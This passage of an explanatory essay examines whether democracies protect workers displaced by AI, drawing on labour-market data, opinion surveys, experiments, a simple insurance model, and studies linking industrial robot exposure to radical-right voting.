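# How democracies respond to AI job loss, and whether they protect workers

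## What protection from AI job loss means, and how democracy could supply it

When a machine or an AI system takes over paid work, some people lose their jobs and others never get jobs they would otherwise have had. In a democracy, these people can vote, and unions and parties may take up their cause. Political economists, who study how politics and markets shape each other, have long asked whether this political pressure leads to real help for the workers who lose out. Their earlier research was mostly about industrial robots and competition from imports, which hit factory workers hardest. Generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code on request, now raises the same question for office workers.

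In February 2026, about 63% of Americans, including 62% of Republicans, thought that AI would lead to fewer jobs, according to an Economist/YouGov survey that PYMNTS described in *Lawmakers Push for Better Data as AI’s Workforce Impact Comes into Focus* (2026). Congress had not yet passed any significant law on the matter. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) gives some reasons for the hesitation: the losses are scattered, whereas factory closures once devastated whole towns; technology companies are major donors; and unions represent only a small share of the office workers now at risk.

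Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, told a Harvard audience in November that she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would address AI job loss, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). Raimondo has a stake in the issue because she co-founded RAISE US, a bipartisan nonprofit that works mainly with states and large employers. It started in June with more than $500 million for education and training. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026) in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

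### Displacement, exposure and perceived risk

Arguments about AI and jobs often run three different things together. Software developers make a good example, because all three apply to them.

Exposure is the degree to which a technology could do an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone has lost work. Software developers' exposure rose very fast. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a widely used coding test, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024.

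Displacement is the loss of an existing job, or of one that an employer would have offered, because a machine or AI system now does the work. For example, a firm starts using AI to write routine code. It lays off one developer and decides not to advertise the two junior posts it fills every summer. A graduate who would have got one of those posts takes a job in a shop instead. AI has displaced both people, though the graduate does not know it.

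A fall in employment in an occupation exposed to AI is weak evidence that AI has displaced workers. The US employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, and ADP Research, part of a payroll company, saw this as a sign that technology was starting to affect the labour market. But by then AI systems had only just begun to solve more than a few coding problems, so most of the fall probably had other causes.

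Perceived risk is a worker's own estimate of the chance of being displaced. The estimate can be much too high or too low, but it matters here because people vote on what they believe. Surveys often measure something related instead. The 63% who expect fewer jobs are judging the country's prospects, and many of them may feel safe in their own jobs. In the summer of 2026, YouGov asked 1,250 American workers, in a survey for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

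The 3% figure is hard to reconcile with official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that about 164 million people were in work in the US in November 2026, and 3% of that is 4.9 million. The bureau's *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) puts the number of workers displaced for any reason between 2023 and 2025 at 7.4 million, so AI would have to account for about two-thirds of them. Sampling error in a survey of this size is only about one percentage point either way, so some of those who said yes were probably guessing at their employer's reasons.

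The official count covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. These categories don't show whether AI was the cause, and the count leaves out graduates who were never hired.

### The American labour market in late 2026

That omission matters because most of the evidence that AI is displacing workers concerns hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which does labour-market research, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if those jobs had kept growing at their 2005–19 rate, as Irwin and Brown report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.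 The researchers attribute the gap to people employers never hired, and they treat AI as one possible cause alongside higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom.

A gap of this kind depends on the trend line, and an economy may have left its 2005–19 path for reasons unrelated to software. The report's figures on job advertisements point a little more directly to AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole barely moved.

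Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, track employees using payroll records from ADP. They find that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI is about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the comparison group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), so about half of the shortfall reflects growth in the comparison group. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The change comes mainly from reduced hiring and is strongest in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them.

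The evidence that AI caused the gap is mixed. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening well after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and decline to estimate how much of the gap AI caused.

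Danish data avoid one of these difficulties because they record which firms adopted AI and when. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, compared each firm with the employment path it was already on. By late 2025, firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind their path than firms that had not adopted it. The whole effect came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but barely changed layoffs or wages. These firms employ too few people to noticeably affect national employment.

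So far none of this has produced broad unemployment. The American rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and among graduates aged 25 and over it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. The labour market is somewhat weaker than these rates suggest. The number of unemployed people fell by 913,000 over the year, but the number in work also fell, by 123,000, so the improvement came entirely from people leaving the labour force. Rainey notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) that analysts disagree about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because he thought most people who want a job have one, while others were alarmed. Only 328,000 people had recently looked for work and then stopped because they believed there was none for them, which is evidence against a large hidden pool of workers who have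 given up.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied a group in which job losses from AI should appear early. Unemployment among new graduates peaks every summer, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months of earlier years. They found no spike relative to earlier years, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

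These results can all be true at once. A graduate who wanted to write software but now works in a shop isn't counted as unemployed, but still adds to the shortfall in exposed occupations. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus think tank similarly told a Senate subcommittee in July that there had been no broad job loss from AI yet, and that the pattern among young workers fits slower hiring better than layoffs.

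The evidence on pay is less settled. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, uses logs of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to measure exposure by what people use AI for. It finds no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues and the Danish researchers find instead that the adjustment came in jobs, with little or none in pay. If Edlich and Slok are right, help that begins only when a job ends will miss much of the harm.

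### Four kinds of response

Governments can respond at several points in this process. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of speeches in 33 national parliaments, sorts the responses by purpose into enablement, restriction, training and compensation. We can follow these through the working lives of the developer and the graduate.

Enablement is public support for adopting AI, such as subsidies, infrastructure and tax relief. It takes effect before the firm has decided anything, and by making AI cheaper to adopt, it may cause the developer to be laid off sooner. Its defenders answer that investment creates work, and Rainey credits AI spending with helping manufacturing add 13,000 jobs in November. But those jobs go to whoever is able to take them, so enablement protects the developer only if some of the gains reach that worker.

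Restriction means rules on whether, how fast or on what terms employers may use AI. It includes advance notice, human review of automated decisions, bans, and taxes meant to slow replacement. It acts at the moment of the employer's decision, while the developer still has a job, and in its stronger forms it can stop the displacement from happening. The weaker forms may do little. About 45% of displaced workers with at least three years in their job had written notice that it would end, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found, and they were no more likely than the others to be back in work when the survey took place. (This is not a clean test, since notice was more common when a whole workplace closed or moved.)

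Training is publicly supported teaching of new skills to workers whose jobs are changing or gone. It can come before or after a job loss. Either way, it works only if employers are hiring afterward, which is in doubt for people at the start of their careers.

Compensation is income support for people who have already lost work, so it comes last. Unemployment insurance pays for a limited time. Wage insurance tops up the earnings of people who have had to take a worse-paid job, which is common. Of the long-tenured displaced workers who had gone from one full-time job to another, only about 49% were earning as much as before in January 2026, against 62% two years earlier. Both schemes depend on a previous wage, so they could cover the developer but not the graduate. Of the usual forms of compensation, only something like a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would reach the graduate.

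A few ideas fit none of the four. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to spend part of the revenue from AI-driven productivity on creating jobs in care, education and public services. The aim is to replace lost work as well as lost income.

Most earlier research on automation and politics dealt with compensation and training, which address harm to workers after it happens. Chueri and Törnberg argue that with AI the conflict starts earlier, over its adoption. In the parliaments they studied, compensation makes up only 2.3% of the responses that speakers mention.

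### The hopeful argument

Why expect a democracy to supply any of this? The case for optimism is a chain of five premises.

1. Workers whom AI has displaced, or who fear that it will displace them, want protection.
2. They act on that wish politically, by voting on it, organising around it or changing party over it.
3. Parties see votes to be won and compete to offer protection.
4. Legislatures enact it, despite organised opposition from those who would bear the cost.
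5. It reaches the people harmed, soon enough and in large enough amounts to matter.

All of this assumes that workers keep enough influence for the process to keep working. Part of that influence comes from voting, and part comes from employers needing labour and losing money when work stops. If AI weakens that need, workers might win protection but be unable to defend it ten years later.

Polling appears to give the chain some support. In a survey that Garekar cites, nearly two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI than the government has so far supplied, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The political scientist Matt Levendusky sees "real potential rewards to either party" in this view. But wanting AI regulated in general doesn't necessarily mean wanting help for displaced workers, still less choosing a candidate because of it.

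Each premise also depends on the ones before it. Parties have little reason to offer what few voters ask for, and a generous law does not help a worwho cannot qualify under it. One failure can therefore be enough to prevent protection, even if the other premises hold. If each of the five had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In reality they are not independent. A surge in public anger could strengthen several at once, and a well-funded campaign against protection could weaken both what parties offer and what legislatures pass.

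Workers can get some protection without a new vote. They can claim existing unemployment insurance, and their unions can enforce contracts. Members of the NewsGuild, for example, won an arbitration case that forced the owner of the news site Politico to shut down two AI tools in May 2026. The developer may be able to use one of these protections. The graduate has no union, cannot claim unemployment insurance, and may never learn that AI contributed to a job not being advertised, so it is not obvious what the graduate would ask a politician for.

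## Whether threatened workers ask for protection

Unlike the graduate, workers who see a threat coming can ask for help in advance, much as people insure a house against fire. Most research on the hopeful argument's first premise, that threatened workers want protection, starts from this comparison with insurance.

### Protection as insurance

An older theory, by Meltzer and Richard, explains support for redistribution by current income alone. People with below-average incomes gain from taxes and transfers, so they vote for them. Thewissen and Rueda (2019), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, add the risk of losing that income. Someone on a good salary may still support unemployment benefits because they could lose that salary. Thewissen and Rueda expect support to rise with the chance that a machine will take over a person's tasks, and to rise more steeply among the better paid, who have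 more income to lose.

Thewissen and Rueda make this argument in words, but a small example with numbers shows something that the words don't. Suppose that every worker earns the same wage w. The government takes a share t of the wages of those in work and pays a benefit b to each person out of work. If a fraction p of the workforce is out of work, the budget balances when

b = tw(1 − p)/p.

Now take a worker whose own chance of being out of work is q. With probability 1 − q this worker keeps (1 − t)w, and with probability q the worker lives on b. Assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The worker then wants the tax rate that maximises

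(1 − q) ln((1 − t)w) + q ln(b).

A higher tax lowers the first term and raises the second. The two effects balance when (1 − q)/(1 − t) = q/t, which gives t = q. So each worker wants a tax rate equal to their own risk, and a benefit of b = qw(1 − p)/p.

If everyone faces a 5% risk of losing their job, everyone votes for a 5% tax, which is enough for full insurance. Nineteen workers then support each unemployed person, who receives a benefit of 95% of the wage, the same as the workers' take-home pay.

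In the next case, the risk is concentrated. A fifth of workers, say those in a few office occupations, face a 21% risk, and the rest face 1%. The average is still 5%, so a given tax pays for the same benefit as before. But four-fifths of workers now want a tax of only 1%, and they include the median voter (the one in the middle when voters are lined up by the tax they prefer). A 1% tax pays for a benefit of 0.19w. As many people lose their jobs as in the first case, but each gets a fifth as much.

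It gets worse for the minority as the threat to them grows. If their risk rises from 21% to 41%, the average rises to 9%, but the majority still offers only 1% of its wages. That money now has to support more people, so the benefit falls to about 0.10w. Majority demand recovers only if the risk spreads. If just over half the workforce faced a 9% risk and the rest 1%, the average would again be about 5%, but the median voter would want at least full insurance. ("At least" because this simple model lets high-risk workers ask for a benefit above their old wage, at the expense of safer workers. A real scheme would cap it.)

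The model assumes that everyone earns the same, but differences in income could help threatened workers. In *Insecure Alliances*, Rehm, Hacker and Schlesinger (2012) argue that support for the welfare state is broader when the poor and the insecure are mostly different people. AI threatens software developers and other well-paid staff who used to feel secure. If they notice the threat, they might come to support benefits alongside poorer workers who already do so for other reasons.

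### How large workers think the risk is

Many American workers think they could lose their job to generative AI. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked workers to estimate the chance of this happening within two years. The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among people who use AI at work, and 18% among those who don't.

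Individual estimates vary widely around these averages. About 53% of non-users and 40% of users put the chance below 5%, while one user in ten put it above 50%. So roughly half of all workers think they are nearly safe, and a minority with high estimates pulls the average up. This looks much more like the second version of the example than the first. If the median worker expects a 5% risk and the average is 20%, the model gives a preferred benefit of only about 0.2w (0.05 × 0.80 ÷ 0.20).

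Workers fear much more job loss from AI than has been measured so far. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job postings or layoffs in the more exposed occupations. The answers also seem high compared with a survey that didn't mention AI. In 2024, workers surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13% on average, which is about 24% over two years. If the answers about AI were right, AI alone would account for most of that. Asking about one vivid cause probably inflates people's estimates.

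Still, workers in more exposed occupations were more fearful, giving an average estimate of 21%, against 16% in less exposed ones. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, workers who used AI for ten more hours a week gave estimates 3.2 percentage points higher on average. Users with above-median fear were more likely to use AI for programming or mathematics, while less fearful users were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues conclude that people learn what AI can replace by watching it do their work. That is plausible, but people whose work AI does well will also find more uses for it, which could produce the same correlation without any learning.

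The question also misses an important group, which includes the graduate who ended up working in a shop. The developer from the earlier example could answer it sensibly, but the graduate would be estimating the risk to the shop job.

### What threatened workers ask for

According to the insurance model, people at greater risk should want more compensation. In Europe before generative AI, they wanted only slightly more. Thewissen and Rueda used 64,639 survey responses from 17 countries between 2002 and 2012. They scored occupations by routine task intensity, which is how much of the work follows set steps that a computer could take over, relative to abstract and manual tasks. Respondents said on a five-point scale whether the government should reduce differences in income. After controls for income, education and other characteristics, a one-standard-deviation increase in routine intensity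 was associated with 0.042 points more support.

This effect is small. The estimate implies a gap of about 0.16 points between general managers, who have the least routine work in the data, and office clerks, who have the most. The gap between union members and non-members is slightly larger, at 0.18 points. But the result held in all 24 alternative versions of the analysis, including ones that controlled for social class, offshoring and the unemployment rate in the person's occupation.

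It is less clear how far Thewissen and Rueda's results apply to AI. Their survey question was about inequality in general, and people can want help for displaced workers without wanting incomes to be more equal. Their measure of risk is also outdated. They give software development as an example of work that is hard to automate, so developers count as secure in their data.

In the OECD's 2024 Risks that Matter survey, more than 27,000 people in 27 countries rated how likely it was that an AI tool such as ChatGPT would take over their job or job opportunities within five years. About 35% thought it likely or very likely, and the share was similar at every level of education. It varied far more between countries, from around 20% in Estonia and Austria to more than 50% in Turkey and South Korea.

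The survey also asked which policies people would support in response to technological change. These are approximate levels of support after adjustment for education, income, job security, sex and age:

| Policy | Expect AI to replace them | Do not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on robots | 60% | 47% |
| Basic income | 55% | 50% |
| Better unemployment benefits | about half | slightly less |
| Adult training | 53% | over 60% |

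Fear of replacement is most strongly associated with support for a robot tax, a form of restriction. It is barely associated with support for unemployment benefits, the policy closest to the one in the insurance model. People who feel threatened are less supportive of training than other people, possibly in part because training helps only later and they expect to need money soon.

Support for a robot tax did not depend on income, while support for the two forms of compensation, basic income and better unemployment benefits, fell as income rose. Among people who felt threatened, support for the tax was just as high in countries with generous welfare states as elsewhere, but threatened workers in those countries were less inclined to want more welfare. People who thought that many recipients don't deserve their benefits tended to favour robot taxes and training, and to oppose both forms of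 compensation.

People aged 18 to 24 were less likely than older adults to support either training or unemployment benefits, even though the American payroll data suggest that workers in their early twenties have suffered most from AI so far.

*Automation and the future of the welfare state* (Dermont and Weisstanner, 2020) found no association between automation risk and support for a basic income in 21 European countries. The modest gap in the OECD's results may therefore be new, but the two findings don't establish a change over time, because Dermont and Weisstanner measured the risk of people's occupations, while the OECD asked people how threatened they felt.

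All these results are correlations. Someone who distrusts large companies might both expect to lose a job to AI and want to tax robots, without the fear causing the preference. Experiments can avoid this problem by making a random half of the sample more aware of the threat.

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three such experiments. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) reported that telling people about automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), it also did not soften their opposition to immigration and trade, even when they saw evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia review this research in *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024) and note that Zhang's respondents did change their beliefs about the risk.

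Perhaps the threat seemed too distant. Anil Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) tested this in an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Respondents saw forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely changed their support for retraining and other government help, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

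Reading a few sentences in a survey is a weak substitute for watching colleagues lose their jobs, so these null results don't show that real displacement would leave opinion unchanged. The surveys may also have asked about the wrong policies. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, separated compensation from measures to slow technological change, and found that information about the risks raised support only for slowing it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, describe a similar result by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of a language model doing a core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

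By contrast, at least one experiment, described in Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), found that fear of automation increased demand for taxation and redistribution. But workers in that study planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation, which is awkward for governments whose standard response to AI is training. The evidence that a threat makes people want compensation is therefore mixed, while the evidence that it makes them want restriction is more consistent.

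### Concern for other people

People also vote for insurance that they don't expect to use themselves. Political scientists call a preference *sociotropic* if it rests on what is good for society as a whole. In the insurance model, some concern for others can greatly increase the benefit that safe workers want. Suppose these workers, whose risk is 1%, care equally about their own prospects and those of the average worker, whose risk is 5%. They would then vote as if their own risk were 3%, and the benefit they want would triple from 0.19w to 0.57w.

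Much of the concern about AI seems to be of this kind. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found in surveys in the United States and Germany that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects.

Haslberger and colleagues designed their experiment to tell the two motives apart. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts. All did three office-style tasks: improving a hostile email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing texts, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged a random 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. If the insurance model is right, seeing what AI can do should make people fear for their jobs, and that fear should make them want protection.

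Using ChatGPT did not significantly change the share of people who thought AI or other technology was likely to replace them within five years, which was about 19% in the control group. It made people like AI more, and the share who wanted the government to limit some forms of AI fell by 8 percentage points, from 67%. Yet support for government training rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Support for guaranteed jobs and for a decent standard of living for the unemployed rose by 0.14 and 0.13 points, though these two results were only marginally significant. Haslberger and colleagues conclude that the users expected to gain from AI themselves but thought that others might lose.

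There are two reasons to be careful with this explanation. First, when asked to describe in their own words what mattered most about AI and work, the ChatGPT group wrote slightly less about job losses and the need for government help, and more about the limitations of AI. People who had just become worried about other workers should have done the opposite. Second, the sample was two-thirds male, and support for the unemployed rose by about 0.28 points among men but fell by about 0.29 among women. The average effect would be about zero in a sample with equal numbers of men and women. The increase in support for training also came almost entirely from men.

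The experiment also dates from mid-2023. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) points out that ChatGPT was still new to most workplaces then, and that people may feel more at risk as firms use AI more widely. The American survey suggests this may already be happening, since the heaviest users there were the most afraid.

If both sets of results hold up, people who feel threatened by AI lean towards slowing it down and away from worker training, while people who find it useful lean the other way. Both groups want workers protected in some sense, but a politician trying to build a majority may lose the supporters of one kind of protection by offering the other.

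People agree more readily on vaguer questions. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found strong support for regulating AI, with no significant differences between occupations. They take this as a sign that worries about job displacement are widely shared. But when respondents chose between hypothetical proposals for AI in the workplace, they had no clear preference for government rules over self-regulation by technology firms. They did prefer that governments regulate AI in policing and war.

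### From opinion to action

The insurance model puts a price on protection, 5% of wages in its first version, but surveys rarely do. Haslberger and colleagues acknowledge that their questions involved no trade-offs, and the survey by Battiston and colleagues let people choose as many policies as they liked. It is therefore hard to tell how much support would remain if people had to pay higher taxes for these policies. The demand for higher taxes in the study that Naked Capitalism describes is a hint that some would, but people who want higher taxes may not be willing to pay them themselves.

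Battiston and colleagues tested people's willingness to act. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and gave them a chance to sign a real petition on Change.org. In the control group, 66% thought that AI would reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Few knew much about the subject, and only 24% correctly answered that language models work by prediction rather than by following fixed rules or imitating the human brain.

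Everyone outside the control group read one of three short statements by a fictional politician. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Respondents then said what they wanted from government and whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition.

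The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 points more likely to give job losses as an argument. But the statements didn't create a clear demand for particular kinds of help. Support for redistribution rose by similar small amounts whichever statement people had read.

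None of the statements made people more willing to act. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one of the petitions. The optimistic statement reduced this by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. When Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

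The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, slightly overstates these results. A politician who wants to protect workers would presumably sound like the pessimistic statement, which neither reduced nor increased mobilisation on average. People over 65, most of whom no longer work, became 7.7 points more willing to sign the pessimistic petition, but this is one subgroup out of many and the result could be chance.

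The results for individual countries are also less certain than the overall result. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by 5.1 points in the United States. The estimated reductions in Germany and Italy were smaller, between 1.4 and 3.0 points, and not statistically significant. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries, so the effect may not be specific to the United States.

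Fatigue is another possible explanation, but two results count against it. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, which may have left them less willing to do anything further, and some gave up at that point. But the group that read the pessimistic statement took the same kind of test and did not become less willing to sign, and reweighting the sample to correct for the dropouts made the results slightly stronger.

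About 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did. This gap is the largest in the study, and it is unrelated to the statements. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% chose the pessimistic one, which was devoted to protecting workers, so only about 1% of all respondents signed a petition of that kind.

The low number of signatures may not count heavily against the first premise. Signing meant following a link at the end of a long survey and giving one's name publicly, and many people who care about an issue wouldn't bother. The study had no petition on immigration or prices for comparison, so we can't say that AI mobilises people less than other subjects do. Battiston and colleagues also note that 3% of the population would be 6.8 million signatures in the United States, which is more than enough for a serious campaign. But their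 figure assumes that everyone gets the same direct invitation as the respondents did.

The experiment provides the least evidence about voting, the political action that takes the least effort. Most voters go to the polls for other reasons anyway, so even a mild wish for protection could decide their choice between two candidates. But one of the candidates has to offer protection, and the voter has to care about it more than about the candidates' other differences.

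## How automation has changed votes

Industrial robots provide the best evidence on how people vote when machines threaten their work. They spread through European and American factories over more than two decades and many elections. If the hopeful argument's second premise is right, threatened workers should have used those elections to seek protection. Some did change how they voted, but they moved mainly to the nationalist right rather than to the parties most likely to compensate them.

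### How researchers isolate the effect of robots

A simple comparison of votes in places with many robots and places with few would be misleading. Firms buy more robots when business is good, and voters may favour mainstream parties in good times, which could hide a real effect of automation on votes. Strong local unions might also influence both robot purchases and votes.

Researchers therefore start by calculating each region's exposure from the industries it had before robots became common. For each industry, they multiply

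(old share of the region's jobs) × (new robots per worker in that industry nationwide)

and add up the results. Suppose that car making once employed 20% of workers in one region and 2% in another, and that no other industry uses robots. If the country's car makers install ten robots for every thousand of their workers, exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers in the car region and 0.2 in the other. Because the job shares are old, they can't reflect anything that robots later did to the region.

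Researchers then replace the national robot figures with figures for the same industries in other countries. Economists call these foreign figures an *instrument*. Politics in northern Italy did not lead French and Swedish car makers to buy robots, so if they all automated at about the same time as Italian ones, the likely cause was better or cheaper machines. The final estimate uses only the part of each region's exposure that foreign robot purchases can predict.

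Car-making regions also differ from other regions in ways that have nothing to do with robots, and using robot figures from other countries does not remove those differences.

### Western Europe

*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) applied this method to 83 legislative elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. It compared districts within the same election, so national events could not explain the result. Radical-right parties' vote share was 1.8 percentage points higher where exposure in the two years before the election was one standard deviation higher.

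That is a large effect, since these parties averaged only 5.7%, but its size is uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.4 points, and the estimate without the instrument is about 0.8 points.

District results don't show whether displaced workers or their neighbours moved to the right. Surveys of individuals can help, but a person's current job can be a misleading measure of their exposure to automation. A car worker who lost a job to a robot may now be a janitor in a fast-food restaurant, and researchers who looked only at the current job would count this person as fairly safe from automation. They would misclassify a graduate who works in a shop in the same way.

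Anelli and colleagues estimated which jobs each person would probably have had in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region. They measured the person's exposure to automation by combining the automation risk of those jobs with the growth in robots in the person's country. Among about 98,000 survey respondents, one standard deviation more exposure made a radical-right vote 2.8 percentage points more likely. The effect was 1.3 points when the researchers replaced expert scores of automation risk with workers' own views from a 1997 survey.

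A later version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), covers 13 countries and reaches the same conclusion. According to Bocconi University, where all three researchers work, support for the radical right is 3.5 percentage points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th, compared with average support of around 5%.

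The individual measure has an important weakness. Everyone in a country experiences the same national growth in robots, so people voting in the same election differ in exposure only by age, sex, education and region. Men with little education may support the radical right for many reasons unrelated to robots. The instrument doesn't solve this problem, because it changes only the robot figures, not the personal characteristics. In the 2019 paper, controls for occupational class, basic values and views on gay rights reduced the estimate by about a quarter. The individual results are consistent with the district results, but they would not be convincing alone.

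Im and colleagues, whose study Anelli and colleagues summarise, took a simpler approach. In survey data from eleven countries, they found that workers whose current occupations were at higher risk of automation were more likely to vote for the radical right. This result concerns people who still have threatened jobs, so we can infer little from it about those who no longer do, such as the janitor. It is also a correlation, and whatever leads people into routine jobs may also influence their politics.

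### The United States in 2016

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win the presidency. Across 3,108 counties, they compared the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 with growth in exposure to robots between 2011 and 2015.

In the preferred estimate, one standard deviation more exposure to automation raised Trump's share of the vote by about one percentage point. The estimate relies on the industries each area had in 1980 and accounts for education, ethnicity, manufacturing employment, competition from Chinese imports and differences between states.

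Frey and colleagues also tried an instrument based on robots in ten European countries. It worked in simple comparisons, but with the full set of controls it hardly predicted American exposure to robots, and the estimate became too imprecise to be useful. Their preferred result therefore depends on American robot purchases, which could partly reflect conditions in the American economy.

The paper by Frey and colleagues is best known for its estimate that if exposure to robots had grown by 95% less, Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Hillary Clinton would have become president. But in this scenario Clinton wins Pennsylvania by only 0.01% of the vote, about 600 votes, and she loses the election without that state. If the effect of robots were very slightly smaller, Trump would still have won. Many other factors could also have decided such a close election.

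Even if automation led some people to vote for Trump, they were not clearly demanding protection from machines. Trump barely mentioned technology in the campaign. Frey and colleagues point out that his promise to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs implied some restriction on automation, but they doubt that many voters noticed.

### Workers who stay and workers who leave

None of these studies follows the same people over time, so they can't separate the fear of losing a job from the experience of losing it. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer 2020) uses panel surveys from the UK, Germany and Switzerland, which interview the same people repeatedly and record when someone leaves a routine job and how that person votes afterwards. Kurer weighted the data to make workers with different careers more comparable.

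In an early summary of the research, Kurer reports that support for conservative and right-wing populist parties comes from fear of social decline rather than actual hardship. The support fades once workers leave their routine jobs, whether they end up better or worse off. But weighting the survey data can only correct for differences that the surveys recorded, and routine jobs may be declining for reasons other than technology.

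A check by Anelli and colleagues fits Kurer's account. When they measured exposure by people's current occupations, which left out everyone without a job, the effect on radical-right voting was about as large as before, so people who still had threatened jobs were part of the shift.

If Kurer is right, compensation comes too late to influence these votes, because the radical right appeals to people most while they are still working and afraid.

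### Why threatened workers did not move to the left

In the European surveys described earlier, workers in routine jobs favoured redistribution slightly more than other people did, which should have helped left-wing parties. To test this, Anelli and colleagues sorted parties by their economic policies and their attitude to trade and international cooperation. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance of voting for each type of party when a person's exposure to automation rises by one standard deviation.

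| Type of party | Risk scored by experts | Risk perceived by workers |
|---|---|---|
| Protectionist right | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| Protectionist left | +0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Pro-trade left | −1.4 | −0.5 (not significant) |
| Liberal right | −1.4 | −0.8 |

The protectionist left offered both redistribution and protection from foreign competition, but it gained little or nothing. The estimate based on expert scores is consistent with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of nearly two.

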